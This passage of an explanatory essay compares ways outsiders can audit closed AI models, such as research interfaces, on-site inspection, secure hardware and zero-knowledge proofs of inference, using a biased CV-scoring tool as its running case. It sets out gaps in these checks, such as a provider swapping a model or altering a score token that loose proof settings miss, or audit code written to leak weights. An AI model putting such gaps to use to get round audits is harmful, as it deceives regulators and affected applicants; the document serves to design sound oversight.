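| On-site testing | Investigators and their questions | Whatever the company shows them | Anything outside the agreed scope | The company, to show complete records | Expert time |
| Secure hardware | Encrypted model, test code and test cases | A signed test result | Weights and test cases | The chip maker, and whoever checked the code | Special hardware and setup |
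| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model and a request | That this model gave this reply | Weights | The cryptography and the software | About 70 to 95 times the usual computing |
| Open weights | Nothing | Everything in the model | The vendor's and employer's records | The vendor, about which version it uses | Her own hardware |

### Why providers keep the weights

In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone then posted the whole model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the leak as an example of accidental exposure. Google supported the report, which was written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies.

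The report rates how much each kind of access adds to risks such as theft, tampering and stolen passwords. Reading a model's internals carries a high risk of theft, and ordinary queries carry a medium risk because a competitor can still train a copy on the answers. Permission to change the internals gets the most high ratings, while access to system prompts and settings gets none above medium. These ratings are rough expert judgements about closed models, and the report leaves out access by regulators. Still, they suggest that the records most useful to the rejected payroll applicant are among the safer things to share. She needs the vendor's prompt rather than the provider's, but it is hard to see why sharing it would be more dangerous.

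Hurel and colleagues recommend passwords that expire automatically, computers that block file exports, and logs of everything an evaluator does. The logs help protect the model, but they also let the vendor see which CVs the auditor uses. The European Commission can order a provider to switch off such logging, but a private auditor would have to negotiate for this. As a compromise, a third party could hold the logs and open them only if it suspected a breach.

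### Running an approved analysis

With a research interface, the outsider sends a program to the provider, which runs it alongside the model and returns the output. Tlaie and Farrell call the fullest version "de facto white-box" access, because the outsider can run any analysis without copying the weights. In the payroll case, her program could score several hundred CVs, erase the model's internal representation of sex, score them again and return the average change in score.

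The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US academic service, already works roughly this way. Researchers write their analyses with a software library called NNsight, and the service runs them on shared machines. But the models it hosts are open, so it addresses the expense of hardware, not secrecy. Tlaie and Farrell cite it as evidence that the tools exist, but they give no results from an audit of a closed commercial model.

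A provider of a closed model would also have to limit what the interface returns. If it returned every activation for any input, a competitor could use them to help copy the model. Returning only summary figures reduces this risk. When the CVs belong to real people, the provider can also add a little random noise to each figure so that the figure reveals almost nothing about any one person. This technique is called differential privacy.

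The noise need not make a fairness test unreliable. Suppose the program reports how many of 385 women's CVs passed. At a common privacy setting (ε = 1), the noise changes the count by three or less about 95% of the time. This shifts the pass rate by less than one percentage point, while the margin of error from sampling is about 5 points. With only 25 CVs, the same noise could shift the rate by 12 points.

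The outsider still has to trust the provider to run her program on the right model and return the true result. The provider can also refuse to run it. Requiring the provider to give reasons for a refusal, and letting someone else review them, would make it harder to reject a program just because the result might be embarrassing.

### Testing on the company's premises

Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site testing the safest option because secret material never leaves the building. They judge an international system of such testing unfeasible for now, since governments may see foreign inspectors as spies and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest voluntary visits in the meantime. The METR and Redwood inquiry at OpenAI in 2026 was one such visit. It showed that on-site work is practical when the company agrees, but OpenAI limited the inquiry's scope and queries,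 which shows how much control the host can keep.

On-site work is particularly good for examining records. Suppose the payroll vendor's tool drops a page from 5% of CVs. If an investigator at the vendor's office compared 60 randomly chosen CVs with the text the model received, she would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such error. She could do this in a day or two, and no CV would have to leave the building. She would need a complete list of applications to draw the sample from, and she could check the vendor's list against one supplied by the employer.

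Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to show anyone. That seems risky if the audited company supplies the AI, since the auditors can't check the summary against the original.

Expert time is the main constraint. According to Hurel and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models in two years. A regulator with similar staff could not visit every vendor of hiring software, so it would have to choose vendors at random or respond to complaints.

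### A private test on a private model

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read what is running inside. Beresford (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposes using one to test a secret model with a secret test:

1. The provider loads the weights, and the auditor loads the test code and test cases.
2. The protected hardware runs the test.
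3. The hardware signs a statement that links the model, the code and the test cases to the result, and the parties publish it in a public register.

Users could later check that they were dealing with the model that passed. This would help when an endpoint runs a different model from the one auditors examined.

Keeping both the model and the test secret would be useful in hiring. An equality body could reuse a hidden set of test CVs every year without the vendor tuning its tool to pass. The vendor's software and system prompt would also have to run on the protected hardware, because otherwise the test would cover only the provider's model.

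Someone also has to read the test code before it runs, since a dishonest auditor could write a test that prints out the model's weights. If the provider reads the code, it learns something about the test. Beresford's design lets auditors share their code and data only with a regulator, which could check the code instead.

Beresford's prototype ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. A few months earlier, Tlaie and Farrell had called this kind of hardware the most promising way to keep inputs private, but said nobody knew whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion, so the prototype shows that the hardware can handle models at the lower end of that range. Running a leading commercial model spread across many processors is harder.

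Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that this method only moves trust to the chip maker. The maker's keys and software have to be sound, and the chip must not leak secrets through signals such as power use. The method also ties the provider to particular chips. Song is proposing a rival method, but the objection is fair. For a hiring audit, though, trusting a chip maker with no interest in the result seems much better than trusting the vendor.

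Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so in principle it could remove the need to trust the hardware. Tlaie and Farrell say it is far from ready for modern language models.

### Proving which model gave a reply

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, it works in four stages:

1. Commitment: the provider publishes a short code calculated from the weights. It can't change the weights later without the code ceasing to match, and nobody can work out the weights from the code.
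2. Computation: the model receives a request and produces a reply, and the provider keeps the intermediate values.
3. Proof: from these values, the provider calculates a proof that the committed weights turn this request into this reply.
4. Check: anyone with the commitment, request, reply and proof can run a checking program, which doesn't need the weights.

Checking a calculation can take less work than repeating it. Language models mostly multiply large grids of numbers, called matrices, and in the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds published a method for checking such a product. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C. The checker picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether A × (B × r) = C × r. For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The true product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but suppose the claimed C has a 9 in place of the 8. With r = (1,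 3), the left side is (16, 34) and the right side is (16, 37), so the checker knows that the claimed product is wrong.

Multiplying two matrices with 5,000 rows and columns the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while checking the result takes 75 million. If the checker draws r from a billion possible values after seeing the claim, a false answer has at most about a one in a billion chance of passing. Proof systems for language models build on related ideas and add ways to hide the matrices.

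#### Costs and model sizes

These proofs looked impractical in November 2025, when *DiFR* reported that a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (a single run) of a model with 13 billion parameters. It also cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days if every token needed its own proof.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The motive, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), is that users can't tell whether a reply came from the model they asked for or from one that a routing service substituted to save money. The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable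 inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one processor handled about 110 tokens per second. The commitment takes 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests.

The same month, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described a system that proves replies from models with about 32 billion parameters.

| System | Largest model tested | Cost of proving | Size of a proof | Time to check | Hides the weights |
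|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes per forward pass | 183 kB (7-billion model) | 2.4 seconds (7-billion model) | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion in use | 72 to 94 times ordinary use, per processor | About 19 MB | About 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | About 32 billion | 41 to 50 times ordinary use | 106 to 477 MiB | 19 to 56 seconds | No |

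The multiples aren't directly comparable. FlashProve's baseline is a fast commercial setup on eight processors, while Sable's is Solberg's own program on one.

Sable's proofs could work for a single vacancy. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, which is longer than the payroll request. At that rate, proving all four hundred scores would cost about $26. The files would take up more than 50 gigabytes. The provider could also wait and prove only the contested scores, if it had published the commitment before the decision and someone had kept the full requests.

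However, each Sable proof leaks a little information about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs, as many as roughly 50 vacancies of this size would produce, would reveal a closed model entirely. Sable therefore suits open models, whose weights are already public.

Faster methods check only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals a few of them. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. But the provider also reveals some of the weights, and the guarantee holds only if different models produce distinguishable intermediate values.

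Proving how a provider trained a model is harder still. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) estimates that proving a single step of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as much computation as the step itself. A provider is therefore unlikely to prove that it trained a model only on the data it says it used.

#### Gaps between the proof and the product

FlashProve and Sable both generate proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary models round decimals in ways that vary with the hardware. With one of Sable's models, the whole-number version picked the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The proofs would therefore describe what customers get only if the provider served them the whole-number version. Nobody seems to have measured how much switching versions would change a hiring score, but a few points would matter to an applicant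 near the cut-off.

Song's system instead produces proofs for the model as the provider runs it, including the provider's hidden prompts, by checking random samples of the computation. The main test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and a proof took about seven and a half minutes. With the default settings, almost half of the tokens in a reply could break the rules without detection being guaranteed. The system can still catch a provider that switches to a cheaper model, but a hiring score may be one token in a reply of two hundred, and the provider could change that token and the proof might still pass.

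By default, FlashProve proves a single token, the one the model gives the highest probability of coming next. That may be enough if the tool requests only a score. However, FlashProve's published tests used requests of 1,024 tokens, about half the length assumed for the payroll case, and unlike Sable, it does not check random choices between tokens.

The proof software may contain mistakes too. The FlashProve team verified the method with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. The code is public, so outsiders can look for differences.

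### A valid proof of a bad decision

In Solberg's notation, the proof establishes that

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the reply, W the committed weights, x the request and r the random seed. If the vendor's software dropped the second page of the applicant's CV, x contains only the first page. The provider could then give her a flawless proof that its model scored her 64, and the score would still be wrong. Song makes a similar exclusion explicit: the proof doesn't cover whether information from outside tools is true.

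The proof would still be of some use to her because it would tie the vendor to the exact text it sent, so the vendor couldn't later claim that the model had read both pages. But she would need to see x. A vendor that kept its prompt secret could show the full request to a regulator and give her only the part taken from her CV.

The proof also doesn't cover the employer's cut-off or the recruiter's decision not to open low-scoring files. If a model consistently gives women lower scores, the proofs of those scores will still be valid.

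The same problem affects proofs about whole groups. Tlaie and Farrell suggest that a company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its model passed a fairness threshold. But the company might have chosen a convenient measure of fairness, or tested only 25 CVs from each group. A signed result from secure hardware has the same weakness. Both methods can stop a company from lying about a test result, but people still have to decide whether the test was any good.

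### Downloading the model instead

Open weights make most of these arrangements unnecessary. If the payroll vendor had built its tool on a model that anyone can download, a researcher could examine the activations, run as many tests as her hardware allowed and publish without asking the provider. The model would also remain available after its developer stopped supporting it, so the applicant's expert could rerun her case years later if the vendor had kept the request and settings.

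| Question | Do the weights help? | Who has the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model score names differently under a given prompt? | Yes | Nobody |
| Does its internal representation of sex affect scores? | Yes | Nobody |
| What examples did it learn from? | Usually very little | The model's developer |
| What prompt and CV text did the tool send? | No | The vendor |
| Did the vendor train the model further? | No | The vendor |
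| Why was the cut-off 70? | No | The employer |
| Did a person read her application? | No | The employer |

It is easy to overlook that a vendor can download a public model, train it further on past hiring decisions and keep the new weights to itself. The vendor could then truthfully say that its tool uses an open model, even if the bias came from the further training, which nobody else could see. Sable could help because anyone can recalculate its commitment from the public weights. If the vendor's proofs matched that commitment, the researcher would know that the tool ran the same weights she had downloaded.

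Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take them back. Hurel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a criminal tool whose creator claimed to have trained an open model on material about malicious software. This is a serious objection to publishing the most capable models, but it has less force for hiring, because a vendor doesn't need a model that can break into computers to rank payroll clerks. The models in Solberg's tests are small enough to run on a single processor, though a vendor would still have to check that a smaller model judged CVs well enough.

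### Who pays, who chooses the tests and who publishes

If the vendor pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For hiring tools, a regulator could charge every vendor a fee and assign the auditors itself.

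Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own measures and widen an audit when new problems come up. This conflicts with some of the security advice from Hurel and colleagues, who suggest limiting an evaluator's access to a defined task. For example, an auditor whose interface only lets her test the effect of names would need new permission to test career gaps, even if she noticed that they mattered more. Such limits make sense for a model that can write working cyberattacks, but a vendor would find them much harder to justify for a tool that reads CVs.

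*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a recent evaluation of Anthropic that shows why publication matters. In August, the company publicly reported that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR was allowed to read a private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR could therefore correct the impression the public report gave, but readers could not check the figures behind the correction.

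Some delay is reasonable when a finding could help attackers. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours and coordinate what they publish. A finding that a tool gives women lower scores doesn't need the same secrecy. The vendor could have a few weeks to correct factual errors, and then the auditor would be free to publish.

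Even a public register of signed results can mislead if companies publish only the tests they pass. A company could run ten private audits and release only the best one, with a valid signature. To prevent this, the register would have to record each test before it began, so that anyone could see if a result was missing.
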